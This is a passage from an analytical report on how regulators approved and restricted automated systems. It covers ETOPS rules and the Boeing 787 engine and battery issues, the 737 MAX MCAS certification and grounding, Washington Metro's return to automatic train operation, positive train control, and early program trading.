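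The FAA gave its approval in May 1995, but United Airlines, the first to fly the 777, kept to 120 minutes for the first few months to satisfy its pilots. In 2003 a United 777 shut down an engine over the Pacific and flew for 177 minutes on the other before landing safely in Hawaii. DeSantis concluded in 2013 that no extended flight had been lost to a danger the rules were meant to address. That record supports the FAA's decision, though it doesn't show that the same method would work for a technology with less history.

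### The 2018 cut for some Boeing 787s

The Boeing 787 later qualified for diversions of up to 330 minutes. In April 2018 the FAA cut this to 140 minutes for aircraft with certain Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engines, known as Package C, according to AIN's trade-press report *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018). The FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2018), a notice to other regulators, put the number of affected aircraft at about 262, although Rolls-Royce later gave the Package C fleet as 170.

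The trigger was the discovery that the failure of one engine could lead to the failure of the other. Over the previous year, several of these engines had failed and inspectors had found many cracked blades. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) explains that some compressor blades vibrated at high thrust under certain temperatures and altitudes, which gradually weakened them. When one engine stops in cruise, the crew normally increases the other to its maximum continuous thrust, so a long diversion could break the remaining engine.

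This undermined the assumption that the two engines fail independently, even if the fleet's average shutdown rate stayed within its limit. If the strain raised the second engine's chance of failing during a three-hour diversion from one in 17,000 to one in 1,000, the chance of losing both engines would rise about 17-fold. The FAA narrowed the permission without grounding the aircraft. It gave airlines three days to revise their flight manuals and did not wait for public comment. Within days it exempted 787s with new or refurbished blades in both engines, until those engines had flown 300 flights.

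Regulators also tried to keep the two engines from failing together. *Airworthiness Directive 2018-0084R2* (2019), from the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, required an inspection of the surviving engine before the next flight if it had carried the extra load for more than 30 minutes below 25,000 feet. To address a separate fault, corrosion in the turbine blades, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Rolls-Royce plc Turbofan Engines* (2018) required airlines with two susceptible engines on an aircraft to remove one before both passed their blade-life limits. Mixing older and newer blades makes the engines less likely to fail on the same flight, although it makes neither engine more reliable.

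Rolls-Royce began testing redesigned compressor blades in June 2018, and both regulators had certified them by the end of the year. Rolls-Royce's *Trent 1000 Package C ETOPS improvement*, a 2019 announcement, reports that the FAA had raised the limit to 180 minutes for all Package C operators, and that each engine could return to 330 once it had the new blades. In January 2019, the FAA (2019) restricted extended flights for 787-8s with other versions of the Trent 1000. Rolls-Royce's *trent 1000 updates hub* gave 2022 as the planned date for the redesigned blade in one of those groups, Package B.

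### Should similar rules have covered the 787's batteries?

Regulators had already grounded all 50 of the 787s in service in January 2013. A lithium-ion battery had caught fire in a parked Japan Airlines 787 in Boston, and nine days later a battery failure forced an All Nippon Airways flight to make an emergency landing in Japan. Investigators had not found the root cause when flights resumed in April, but Boeing had separated the battery cells better, changed the charging limits and enclosed the battery in a steel box that vented outside the aircraft.

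DeSantis argues that regulators should have treated these batteries like the first engines considered for extended approval, requiring them to accumulate flight hours and meet a reliability target before anyone used them where a failure could threaten a flight. DeSantis considers the 777 a poor precedent because engineers had decades of experience with how jet engines mature but very little with large lithium-ion batteries in aircraft.

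The argument is persuasive about early warnings. All Nippon had replaced ten batteries in the months before the grounding, five of them after the main battery showed an unexpectedly low charge. Japan Airlines had also replaced some and described this as regular maintenance. The 777's special conditions required Boeing to track and promptly report problems that could affect extended flights. A similar requirement for batteries might have led someone to investigate the replacements sooner.

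Better battery containment from the start would probably have done more for safety than a minimum number of service hours. Completing 250,000 hours without a fire would show only that fires occurred less than about once in 83,000 hours, and a fire that could destroy an aircraft must be far rarer than that. Staying near airports would not have prevented a fire either, and firefighters in Boston needed an hour and 40 minutes to control the one there. The FAA had set special conditions for the batteries in 2007 but declined to add the stronger protections against fire, fumes and overheating that the pilots' union requested, saying that its conditions already covered those concerns. The 787 returned to service largely because of better containment.

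## The Boeing 737 MAX: authority that grew without a new review

For the 787's batteries, the FAA had at least written special conditions. While certifying the Boeing 737 MAX, a new version of a 1967 airliner, it wrote 88 papers on particular technical questions, but none was about the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). This flight-control function contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. The FAA then grounded the aircraft for 20 months.

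Two investigations explain most of what happened. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, wrote *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The two reports largely agree on the technical history, though the congressional report is much harsher about motives.

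### How MCAS worked

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines and mounted them higher and further forward to clear the ground. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In a steep turn at high speed, the control column slackened where the rules required a smooth change in force. MCAS corrected this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that pitches the nose up or down.

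1. A sensor beside the nose measured the angle of attack. The aircraft had two, but MCAS used only one on each flight, alternating between them.
2. If the reading was too high while the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted, MCAS activated.
3. MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down, at 0.27 degrees per second, for up to about ten seconds.
4. The pilot could stop and reverse the movement with electric trim switches. If the reading was still high five seconds after the pilot released them, MCAS could start again.

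When a sensor was faulty, the cycle continued until the crew used two cut-out switches to turn off the stabiliser's electric motor. MCAS activated more than 20 times on the first flight that crashed and four times on the second.

### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees per activation. It activated only when both the angle of attack and the G-force were high, so a false angle reading would not have triggered it in ordinary flight. In early 2016 test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March Boeing's programme leaders approved a version that worked at low speeds and could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees, about four times as far. This version no longer required a high G-force, which removed a safeguard against a bad sensor.

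It also made safety depend more on the pilot's reaction time. With the stabiliser moving at 0.27 degrees per second, a single activation would have ended after about two seconds under the original limit, whatever the pilot did, but could continue for about nine under the new one. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds. The stabiliser would have moved about 1.1 degrees by then, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome.

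The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting the four-second figure. It consisted of one second to recognise a fault and three to react, and the three seconds came from guidance written in the 1960s, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Boeing itself had evidence against the figure. In a simulator in 2012, one test pilot dealt with a runaway stabiliser in about four seconds, with help from a colleague. Another took more than ten, and Boeing recorded the result as catastrophic, meaning it would probably have destroyed the aircraft. Boeing repeated the finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 but could find no record of having shared them with the FAA.

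The hazard assessment should have caught this. Boeing later told the FAA that its hazard table still used the preliminary limits on MCAS, and that it had not repeated its analysis of single and multiple failures after the redesign. Its engineers had identified false data from a single sensor as a possible failure but had relied on their judgement instead of analysing it.

Boeing's probability estimates were also questionable. It classed one kind of MCAS failure as hazardous, so the probability of that failure could be no more than one in ten million. Boeing met this limit partly by assuming a one in a thousand chance that the aircraft would be in an unusual part of its flight envelope at the time. The panel objected that this figure was meant for choosing test flights. The FAA does not let makers of automatic landing systems lower their failure estimates in a similar way because fog is rare.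 In any case, both crashes began in ordinary climbs after take-off.

In December 2015 an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The following June, after a test pilot had trouble trimming the aircraft against repeated MCAS activations, an engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was wrong. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which was false. Another wrote that a pilot who kept countering MCAS could gradually end up with the stabiliser badly out of position, but did not consider this a safety problem. Participants at a meeting on 22 June 2016 decided that MCAS did not need to be redesigned to deal with false readings. Boeing has since said that its experts expected crews to manage with familiar techniques.

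### What the FAA knew before certification

Boeing had a commercial reason to make MCAS sound minor. It wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. In 2013 its employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing function, speed trim, because calling it new might have a "greater certification and training impact". A few hours after the redesign was approved in 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked an FAA official for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew about it.

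Boeing says it told the FAA many times that MCAS had changed, and that FAA staff saw the expanded version during test flights. This is compatible with the panel's finding that the agency was "not completely unaware" of MCAS, but the information was scattered among groups that did not put it together. The panel thought a full account would probably have prompted a separate review.

Delegation made such a review less likely. Under a US programme called Organization Designation Authorization, a unit of Boeing employees can approve some of the company's work on the FAA's behalf. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to this unit. The agency initially kept the right to approve the stabiliser's safety analysis, but delegated that to Boeing in December. It certified the aircraft in March 2017. The panel thought extensive delegation could be safe if the regulator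 understood what it was delegating, but concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently.

### Between the two crashes

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor had triggered MCAS. The same thing had happened on the aircraft's previous flight, but that crew landed safely.

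In an emergency directive on 7 November, the FAA warned that a false reading from one sensor could repeatedly push the nose down, and told crews to use the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Neither the directive nor Boeing's bulletin of the previous day mentioned MCAS. Boeing described the function to airlines on 10 November, after they asked for more information.

Within ten days the FAA knew the basic failure and had decided that Boeing must change the design. In December its staff estimated that leaving MCAS as it was would lead to more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the life of the fleet, even with the emergency directive. The estimate assumed that the fleet would reach 4,800 aircraft and that only one pilot in a hundred would fail to respond correctly. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix expected by July 2019.

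The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes the estimate as one crash every two years. That average overstates the predicted risk in the first few months, when the fleet was small. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would be about one per 9,600 aircraft-years. Some 400 aircraft flying until July would accumulate about 230 aircraft-years, so the implied chance of another crash before the fix was around 2%.

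On these figures, waiting was defensible, but the figures depended heavily on the assumption about pilots. If half of them failed to respond in time, as one of the two had in Boeing's simulator, the expected number of crashes before July would be about one. After Lion Air 610 crashed, the observed crash rate was also nearly 30 times the prediction. Airlines had about 240 MAXs at the time and had been flying the type for 17 months, so together the aircraft had flown for at most 340 years. One crash is weak evidence of a rate, and the FAA expected its directive to help, but a discrepancy that large was a good reason to check the assumption before relying on it.

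Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, defended the decision by arguing that pilots are part of the system and that aircraft designs rely on them to act. That is generally true, but in this case crews faced a stick shaker (a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall), conflicting airspeed and altitude readings, and other alerts, all caused by the same bad sensor. Boeing had never tested how pilots would respond to that combination.

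### Why other regulators acted first

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. By 12 March regulators in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the MAX. That evening the FAA said that it still had no basis for grounding the plane, and that no other authority had given it data that would justify action.

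The foreign regulators apparently had no better data than the FAA, but they required less. They treated two similar crashes of a new aircraft within five months as reason enough to stop flights until someone had shown that the MAX was safe. The FAA wanted evidence connecting the crashes before it stopped flights.

A rough calculation supports the foreign regulators. Airliners worldwide had been averaging one fatal crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Given the size and age of its fleet, the MAX had plausibly made about half a million flights by then. Over that many flights, an aircraft with an average crash rate would have had a 1% to 2% chance of two or more fatal crashes. The similarity between the two crashes made coincidence even less likely.

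On 13 March Boeing showed the FAA that the two flights had followed similar paths. It also reported that a part found at the Ethiopian crash site showed the flaps had been retracted, a condition MCAS needed to activate. The FAA, which also had newly refined satellite data, grounded the aircraft that afternoon. Its three-day delay did no known harm, but its decision in December, when it already knew about the fault, was more harmful.

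### The conditions for flying again

The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, on condition that airlines install new flight-control software, reroute wiring, make other changes, and train every MAX pilot in a simulator. The main changes to MCAS brought it closer to an earlier version Boeing had built for the KC-46, a military tanker.

| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX before the crashes | 737 MAX from November 2020 |
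|---|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors used | At least two | One | Two, with a comparison between them |
| Activations | One | Repeated | One for each high-angle event |
| Authority | Limited | Up to 2.5 degrees each time | Low enough for the pilot to keep control with the column alone |

The crashes were the evidence that MCAS should use two sensors. MCAS now turns off for the rest of the flight if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for long enough. Two sensors can reveal a disagreement but not which one is wrong, so the design is not fail-operational like the Trident's three autopilots.

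The limits on repetition and authority addressed a problem that Indonesian investigators had reproduced in a simulator, where the column became too heavy to move after two activations with no response from the pilot. The FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its preliminary summary of the return-to-service review. Boeing dropped its opposition to simulator training in January 2020. FAA pilots flew the revised aircraft that summer, and in September airline crews from several countries tried the new procedures and training in simulators.

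None of this could show statistically that the accident rate would be very low. The case for returning the MAX to service rested mainly on its design. A bad sensor would now disable MCAS instead of triggering it, and Boeing had classed the loss of MCAS as a minor failure. That argument holds only if the aircraft flies safely without MCAS, which the Joint Authorities Technical Review had asked the FAA to check. EASA tested this separately and, when it cleared the MAX in January 2021, reported that the aircraft was stable and had no tendency to pitch up even with MCAS off.

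Testing on a real aircraft still mattered. In January 2020, software that had worked in simulators prevented both flight-control computers on a test MAX from starting properly.

### Boeing's power to certify its own aircraft

The FAA also withdrew Boeing's permission to issue airworthiness certificates for some of its aircraft. Every new airliner needs this certificate, the final confirmation that it is safe to operate, and a Boeing unit used to issue them on the FAA's behalf. The FAA took over the job for the MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production problems.

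It took Boeing far longer to regain this permission than to return the MAX to service. The FAA (2025) let Boeing issue certificates for some MAXs and 787s from 29 September 2025, with Boeing and FAA inspectors working in alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) reported that the two groups' findings on production quality were comparable over eight months. Boeing regained the power to certify all new MAXs and 787s on 20 July 2026, though the FAA continues to inspect and audit its production.

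Having the FAA and Boeing inspect in alternating weeks was a sensible test, because the FAA could compare Boeing's inspections with its own on similar aircraft from the same factories. But Boeing knew it was being compared and may have been more careful than usual. The FAA also published no counts with its decision, so outsiders cannot tell how large a difference the comparison could have detected.

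The comparison tested whether Boeing builds and inspects aircraft properly, but a different problem caused the crashes. A MAX built exactly to its approved design in 2018 would have passed inspection with the original MCAS on board. Preventing a repeat depends on the FAA learning of important design changes and reviewing them again before it approves the aircraft.

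## Train control: automatic driving lost and restored in Washington, automatic braking imposed elsewhere

After a 2009 train collision in Washington, the transit agency WMATA suspended automatic driving, although it had not failed. The agency kept using the automatic protection system that had failed, while dealing with its faulty parts. Boeing, by contrast, had to redesign the function that had contributed to the 737 MAX crashes before the plane could fly again.

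### Detecting, protecting and driving

To run trains automatically, a metro has to detect where they are. Washington's metro uses track circuits, which send an electrical signal along a section of rail to a receiver. When a train enters the section, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the signal from the receiver, so the section registers as occupied. Engineers call this fail-safe because a broken wire or a power cut also removes the signal, which stops trains unnecessarily instead of letting them collide.

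Automatic train protection uses this information to keep trains apart and within the speed limit. It sends each train a speed command, which falls to zero when another train is too close ahead, and brakes any train that goes too fast. Automatic train operation drives the train, accelerating and braking within those limits. It uses markers beside the track to determine when to start slowing for a platform. If a person drives instead, the protection still applies.

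Engineers grade metros from 0 to 4 according to what staff still have to do.

| Grade of automation | What the system does | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Drive by sight |
| 1 | Enforces signals and speed limits | Drive |
| 2 | Also drives between stations and stops at platforms | Sit in the cab, start the train, watch the track and take over if necessary |
| 3 | Also starts the train and responds to obstacles | Travel on board to help passengers and deal with emergencies |
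| 4 | Runs the train in all normal conditions | Need not be on board |

Grade 4 trains have no staff aboard to notice someone on the track, so they usually require platform doors, barriers or sensors. Washington's metro opened in 1976 at Grade 2, dropped to Grade 1 in 2009 and has since returned to Grade 2.

### The Fort Totten collision

Just before 5 p.m. on 22 June 2009, train 214 was under manual control, closely following another train towards Fort Totten station on the Red Line. According to the NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), train 214 stopped on a section of track where the circuit could not detect it. Train 112, which was under automatic control, had also stopped further back. After 39 seconds, its speed command returned to 55 miles an hour because the control system no longer registered a train ahead. It accelerated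 and hit train 214 within about 48 seconds.

The crash killed the driver of train 112 and eight passengers, and 52 people went to hospital. The rear car of train 214 pushed into the front car of train 112 and destroyed about 84% of that car's length.

Electronic modules in the track circuit had been producing a stray signal that resembled the real one. The design protected against a lost signal but not a false one, so the receiver registered an occupied section of track as empty.

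The same kind of failure had nearly caused two collisions near Rosslyn station in 2005. Archived data later showed that the Rosslyn circuit had been faulty since at least 1988, the earliest year with records. Trains had used it for at least 17 years before anyone noticed, presumably because the fault mattered only when one train stopped there and another came up behind. Years of service without a collision were therefore poor evidence that the circuit was safe.

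After the Rosslyn incidents, WMATA developed a better test for track circuits, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed in 2009 knew about it. Crews had recently worked on the circuit near Fort Totten, and the NTSB concluded that the test would have shown them that the circuit was failing to detect trains. The NTSB also criticised WMATA's safety culture and a regional oversight committee that had little authority. The federal government took over the committee's work in 2015 and handed it to a new body, the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), in 2019.

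### In what sense automation was "not at fault"

Randy Clarke, WMATA's chief executive, has said that the 2009 failure had nothing to do with the system that drives the trains, according to Fortune's *The transit world is where innovation goes to die* (2026). He is right, but the failure was still one of automation. Automatic train control includes detection and protection as well as driving, and detection failed. Automatic driving then followed the false command at once, as designed. MCAS also worked as designed when a faulty sensor triggered it.

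It still makes sense to treat the two parts separately, because someone driving train 112 by hand would have received the same command to go at 55 miles an hour. Switching to manual driving therefore did not remove the fault.

WMATA switched to manual driving shortly after the crash, probably because a person might see a stopped train that the track circuits had missed. This was a reasonable precaution until engineers had checked the circuits across the network, but a weak one. Train 112 already had a driver in the cab, and investigators found the emergency brake button pressed, which suggests that she saw the danger too late. Drivers have even less warning in tunnels and on curves.

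The precaution lasted 15 years, far longer than this reasoning justifies. Clarke acknowledged that the crash had "paralyzed" WMATA's automation plans for much of that time.

WMATA had banned automatic driving by rule but left the controls in the cab without a physical lock, which would have enforced the ban better. In March 2023 a Silver Line driver used automatic mode on two trips, and on the second the train overran a platform by one and a half cars. The driver admitted being curious about the system and having used it earlier to rest their hands. In March 2024 another driver took an empty train through seven stations in automatic mode, and WMATA found that the same person had used it four other times. WMSC's *Automatic Train Control Violations* (2024) reports that controllers had failed to notice on their screens that the first driver was using it. An employee discovered the second case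 while investigating something else.

### The return, one line at a time

WMSC spent nearly five years reviewing WMATA's plan to restore automatic driving. WMATA had to identify hazards, estimate their probability and severity, and reduce them. It could not use automatic driving with passengers on board until WMSC concurred. Concurrence means that WMATA has followed its safety certification programme and met its other written safety commitments (WMSC, 2026). Unlike the FAA's approval for long flights by twin-engine airliners, concurrence does not require a particular failure rate.

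WMATA argued that it had dealt with all the safety concerns raised by the 2009 crash, including the faulty circuits. *Metro to begin transition to self-driving trains in December* (Robertson, 2024) reports that it also cited a 2022 review by transit-industry peers, which found that automatic trains improved safety. WMSC's *Minutes* for December 2024 record that it concurred for the Red Line on 9 December. Passengers began travelling on automatic trains there six days later. WMSC approved a return to the line's original, higher speeds at the same time, which made it harder to tell whether automation or speed had caused any later problem.

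Trains soon began to overrun stations, stopping with the front of the train past the end of the platform. By late January 2025 there had been 133 overruns on the Red Line, 119 of them in automatic mode. Some trains also stopped short or entered stations faster than the permitted 42 miles an hour. WMATA initially suspected that drivers were causing overruns by pressing two buttons, one that stopped automatic driving and another that cancelled a station stop. WMSC's *Automatic Train Operation (ATO) Training Verification Inspection* (2025) confirmed that instructors were teaching drivers when not to use these buttons.

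Retraining did not stop the overruns. WTOP's *A warning for Metro about expanding automated train service* reports that the Red Line had about 220 between December and April, compared with 144 on the entire system in 2023. WMSC refused to let automatic driving spread to other lines. Its director of systems engineering, Paul Smith, argued that WMATA could not rely on the system to stop trains at fixed places, which was its purpose. However, WMSC did not halt automatic driving on the Red Line. FOX 5's *Washington Metrorail Safety Commission raises concerns about automated trains, overruns* reports that WMSC's chief executive, David Mayer, wanted to give WMATA a chance to solve the problem. Because the Red Line makes up only about a quarter of the system, WMSC feared more than 1,000 overruns a year if the other lines also adopted automatic driving.

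Clarke told WMATA's board that overruns, in which trains run past the platform, affected reliability and were "not a safety issue". WTOP's *Metro gets approval to expand automation to Green and Yellow Lines* (2025) reports that Clarke described the Red Line's 30 overruns in April as 99.99% reliability, which implies about 300,000 station stops that month. WMSC considered overruns a safety issue. A train that overruns could hit track workers or equipment, and in an emergency passengers might be unable to get out onto the platform and police might be unable to get in.

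Both had a point. Most overruns only inconvenience passengers, because there is usually nothing beyond the platform to hit and automatic protection still keeps the train away from the one ahead. But in January 1996, a train under automatic control on snowy track ran past the platform at Shady Grove, at the end of the Red Line, and hit a parked train, killing its driver.

WMSC approved automatic driving on the Green and Yellow lines on 20 May 2025. By then Red Line overruns had fallen to about one a day, and WMATA was updating the software on its newest trains, the 7000 series, and checking whether drivers followed the rules. The two lines had 25 overruns in their first ten days of automatic driving, compared with 40 on the Red Line, according to WTOP's *Metro’s early tests of automated trains are positive* (2025). This was encouraging, though a fair comparison would have to account for the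 number of station stops on each line.

On 12 June WMSC approved automatic driving on the remaining Blue, Orange and Silver lines, with six conditions. WMATA had to finish correcting the antennas on the 7000-series trains, disable the button that cancelled station stops, investigate overruns, check compliance with the rules, evaluate its training, and analyse at least 180 days of overruns after all lines became automatic. WMSC had earlier demanded that WMATA control the overruns before expansion, but now let it finish the work afterwards. All lines were automatic from 15 June, and overruns rose sharply.

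| Period | Where | Overruns | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, manual driving | Whole system | 144 | 0.4 |
| Mid-December 2024 to early April 2025 | Red Line | About 220 | 2 |
| April 2025 | Red Line | 30 | 1 |
| June 2025 | Whole system | 580 | 19 |
| All of 2025 | Whole system | 1,904 | 5 |
| Average reported in June 2026 | Whole system | Not given | 7.5 |

The figure of 580 comes from WMSC's *Arlington Cemetery Train Approach Speed Adjustment* (2025), which gives only 13 for June 2024. WMSC's *7000 Series Railcar Software Update Initial Observation Run* (2025) gives 538 for the first ten months of 2025, fewer than the 580 for June alone. Different definitions or databases may explain the discrepancy, but all the counts show a large increase.

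The long suspension probably made the problem worse. WMATA introduced the 7000 series in 2015, when automatic driving was already banned, so these trains had run automatically very little before it returned. WMSC's *Minutes* (2026) for March record that WMATA and WMSC had to learn how the trains behaved from trips with passengers. More running without passengers might have revealed the problem at less risk. The causes included the trains' brakes and software, the condition of the track, and drivers' actions.

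WMATA has therefore had to make many small corrections. At Arlington Cemetery station, for example, engineers planned to cut the maximum approach speed from 65 to 50 miles an hour, which would shorten the braking distance by about 40% at the same braking rate. In November 2025 they tested new software overnight on two 7000-series trains, and one train stopped short of its mark at McPherson Square. By June 2026 the software was helping, but commissioners doubted that it would prevent every overrun, according to WMSC (2026).

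### When a driver must take over

Drivers still sit in the cab and must drive by hand in bad weather, when trains in both directions share one track, and when people are working on the line. WMATA's 2024 draft operating plan also required manual driving in rail yards, between yards and terminals, on the sidings where trains reverse, and on trains without passengers. When workers are ahead, a colleague on the platform tells each driver to switch to manual until the train has passed the workers.

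In August 2025 a WMSC inspector used radio recordings and control-centre data to check five trains that had shared a single track near U Street station. WMSC's *Single Tracking Automatic Train Operation Inspection* (2025) reports that all five had switched to manual as required. Five trains are too few to show that drivers reliably follow the rule. If drivers broke it 45% of the time, there would still be a 5% chance that all five complied.

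Later inspections found lapses when trains lost their speed commands and staff had to move them without normal protection. On 18 February 2026 controllers let the drivers of four trains at Capitol South station switch off automatic protection. A train without this protection will not stop automatically for a hazard, so the rules require passengers to get off and normally limit its speed to 15 miles an hour. According to WMSC's *Automatic Train Protection (ATP) Cut Out Inspection* (2026), controllers reserved a clear stretch of track for all four trains but required only the first to unload its passengers and keep to the speed limit. Two days later another train passed a red signal near West Falls Church. Its protection was also off, and its driver had exceeded 15 miles an hour.

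In June a WMSC inspector examined seven occasions when drivers had moved trains without speed commands. In one case the driver had not asked for permission.

### Faster trips, and a harder question about safety

There is fairly good evidence that automatic driving improved the service. WMATA (2026) reports that the average passenger's trip fell from 25 minutes to 23.5, punctuality improved by 2.6%, and operating costs fell by 87 cents a mile. Some of the time saved may have come from the higher speeds that WMATA restored along with automatic driving. *WMATA Restores ATO to All Lines* (Vantuono, 2025) reports that the two changes together cut eight minutes from an end-to-end trip on the Red Line.

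Trains overran their stopping points 7.5 times a day under automatic driving, about 19 times the 2023 average under manual driving. However, the trains were also going faster, and reporting may have changed.

WMATA's main evidence for the safety of automatic driving is that no train in automatic mode has passed a red signal. Passing a red signal can lead to a collision, and drivers across the system did it 14 times in 2024. However, automatic protection should stop a train at a red signal whoever is driving, so the record isn't due to automatic driving alone. WMATA also requires manual driving in many of the situations where drivers make this mistake, such as in rail yards. It would be fairer to compare automatic and manual trips on the same stretches of track, with automatic protection working in both.

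Such a comparison matters because trains passed red signals 11 times in the first half of 2026. WMSC's *Rail Vehicle Operators Entering Stop-and-Proceed Mode Inspection* (2026) counts 12 times in all of 2025 and describes the 2026 rate as statistically higher, but an increase at least this large would happen by chance about one time in nine even if the underlying rate had not changed. Drivers might be losing practice, as the FAA feared airline pilots were, but WMSC's inspections give more direct evidence of broken rules and missing permissions.

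The record is even weaker evidence about fatal collisions. Washington's metro had two in its first 33 years, both involving a train in automatic mode. At that rate, about 94% of years would pass without one, so we can learn almost nothing from a safe first year. The case that automatic driving is now safe depends mainly on the repaired track circuits and on WMATA's ability to detect new faults in them. In February 2026 an alarm indicated that the system might have failed to detect a train on part of the Orange Line. Investigators found that detection had worked throughout and that a temporary equipment setting had caused the alarm.

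WMATA now hopes to run the Red Line at Grade 4, with computers fully in control. In 2025 it estimated that full automation would cost about $5.6 billion, including new signals, upgraded trains and platform doors (WTOP, *Even more automation could be coming to Metro*, 2025). The doors would keep people off the track, but trains would have to stop in line with them. The overruns that Clarke called a reliability problem would then matter much more, especially with no driver on board to correct them.

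### Chatsworth and automatic braking by law

On 12 September 2008, nine months before the Fort Totten crash, a commuter train in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles passed a red signal and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. The NTSB found that the commuter train's driver had been distracted by texting, and that the lack of a system to stop the train automatically had contributed to the crash.

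The NTSB had been recommending such systems for decades. Less than five weeks after Chatsworth, a new law required the main freight railways and intercity and commuter passenger railways to install positive train control (PTC) on much of their network by the end of 2015. The law did not require it for city metros.

PTC supervises the driver but does not drive the train. A computer on the locomotive stores a map of the line and its speed limits and tracks the train's position by satellite or from transponders on the track. It receives the state of signals and switches by radio and continually calculates the train's stopping distance. If the driver does not slow down in time, PTC gives a warning and then applies the brakes. The law required it to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, unauthorised entry into work zones, and trains running through switches set the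 wrong way.

Most railways missed the deadline. They had to develop much of the equipment, obtain radio frequencies, and make their systems work on one another's locomotives. In October 2015 Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and allowed up to two more years for railways that had made enough progress. The Federal Railroad Administration announced in December 2020 that PTC was operating on all of the roughly 57,500 miles of track that required it.

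Two derailments during the delay showed that relying too little on automation can be as deadly as relying on it too much. In May 2015 an Amtrak train derailed in Philadelphia after entering a 50 mph curve at 106 mph, killing eight people. Another derailed at high speed near DuPont, Washington, in December 2017, killing three. The NTSB concluded that PTC would have prevented both crashes.

Congress could reasonably require PTC before it had a long service record because PTC has much less authority than a system that drives the train. Its usual error is to stop a train unnecessarily, which causes delay. If it fails to brake when it should, the driver may still brake. Both must fail for a collision to happen at a red signal, so PTC is valuable even if it is imperfect.

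The two safeguards are not completely independent, however. Most American railways added PTC to their existing signals, which often depend on track circuits. If a circuit failed to detect a stopped train, as happened at Fort Totten, the driver and PTC could both receive the same false clear signal.

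## Automated trading: speed first, limits after the crashes

Congress made railways install automatic braking because train drivers kept making fatal mistakes. US firms adopted trading programs because the programs were faster and cheaper than people, and they did not need a regulator's approval to connect one to a market. Regulators added most of the limits after something had gone wrong.

### From paper tickets to programs

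Brokers on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) used to carry paper tickets to a specialist, the dealer responsible for trading in a particular stock. From 1976, an electronic system called DOT could deliver orders instead. An upgrade in 1984 let brokers send orders for up to 100,000 shares at a time, according to Stories.Finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*. Firms could then buy or sell a whole basket of stocks at once, a practice that became known as program trading.

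Competition later pushed the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) to automate the trades themselves. Rules had barred faster markets from bypassing the prices quoted on its floor, even though a person had to respond to each order. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, ended that protection for manual quotes in 2005. As a result, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), the average time the NYSE took to complete a small order fell from 10.1 seconds to 0.7 between January 2005 and October 2009. Its share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from 79.1% to 25.1% over the same period.

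### The 1987 crash and the curbs on program trading

On 19 October 1987 the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell about 20%. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2006) describes two computer-based strategies that many people blamed for the fall.

In portfolio insurance, pension funds and other large investors sold as prices fell, following models designed to limit their losses. They usually sold index futures, contracts whose value follows a stock index, because this was cheaper than selling shares. In index arbitrage, traders profited from any gap between futures and share prices. When portfolio insurers' selling pushed futures below the value of the shares, arbitrageurs bought futures and sold shares. That lowered share prices, which triggered more selling under the portfolio insurers' models.

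A person approving each order would not have broken this loop, because people were already placing the orders and they were following the models. Portfolio insurers ran their models only periodically, and traders phoned futures orders to Chicago. The programs were one of several causes. Interest rates had also been rising, brokers were demanding record payments to cover losses on futures, and the NYSE was reporting trades more than an hour late.

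The next morning the exchange barred index arbitrageurs from using DOT. The ban helped separate the two markets, but it also removed buyers who would normally have supported futures prices.

The NYSE made a version of the curb permanent in 1988, as Rule 80A. At first it restricted program orders whenever the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, moved 50 points in a day. Later, it let index arbitrageurs sell in a falling market only at prices that did not push a stock down further, and buy in a rising market only at prices that did not push it up further.

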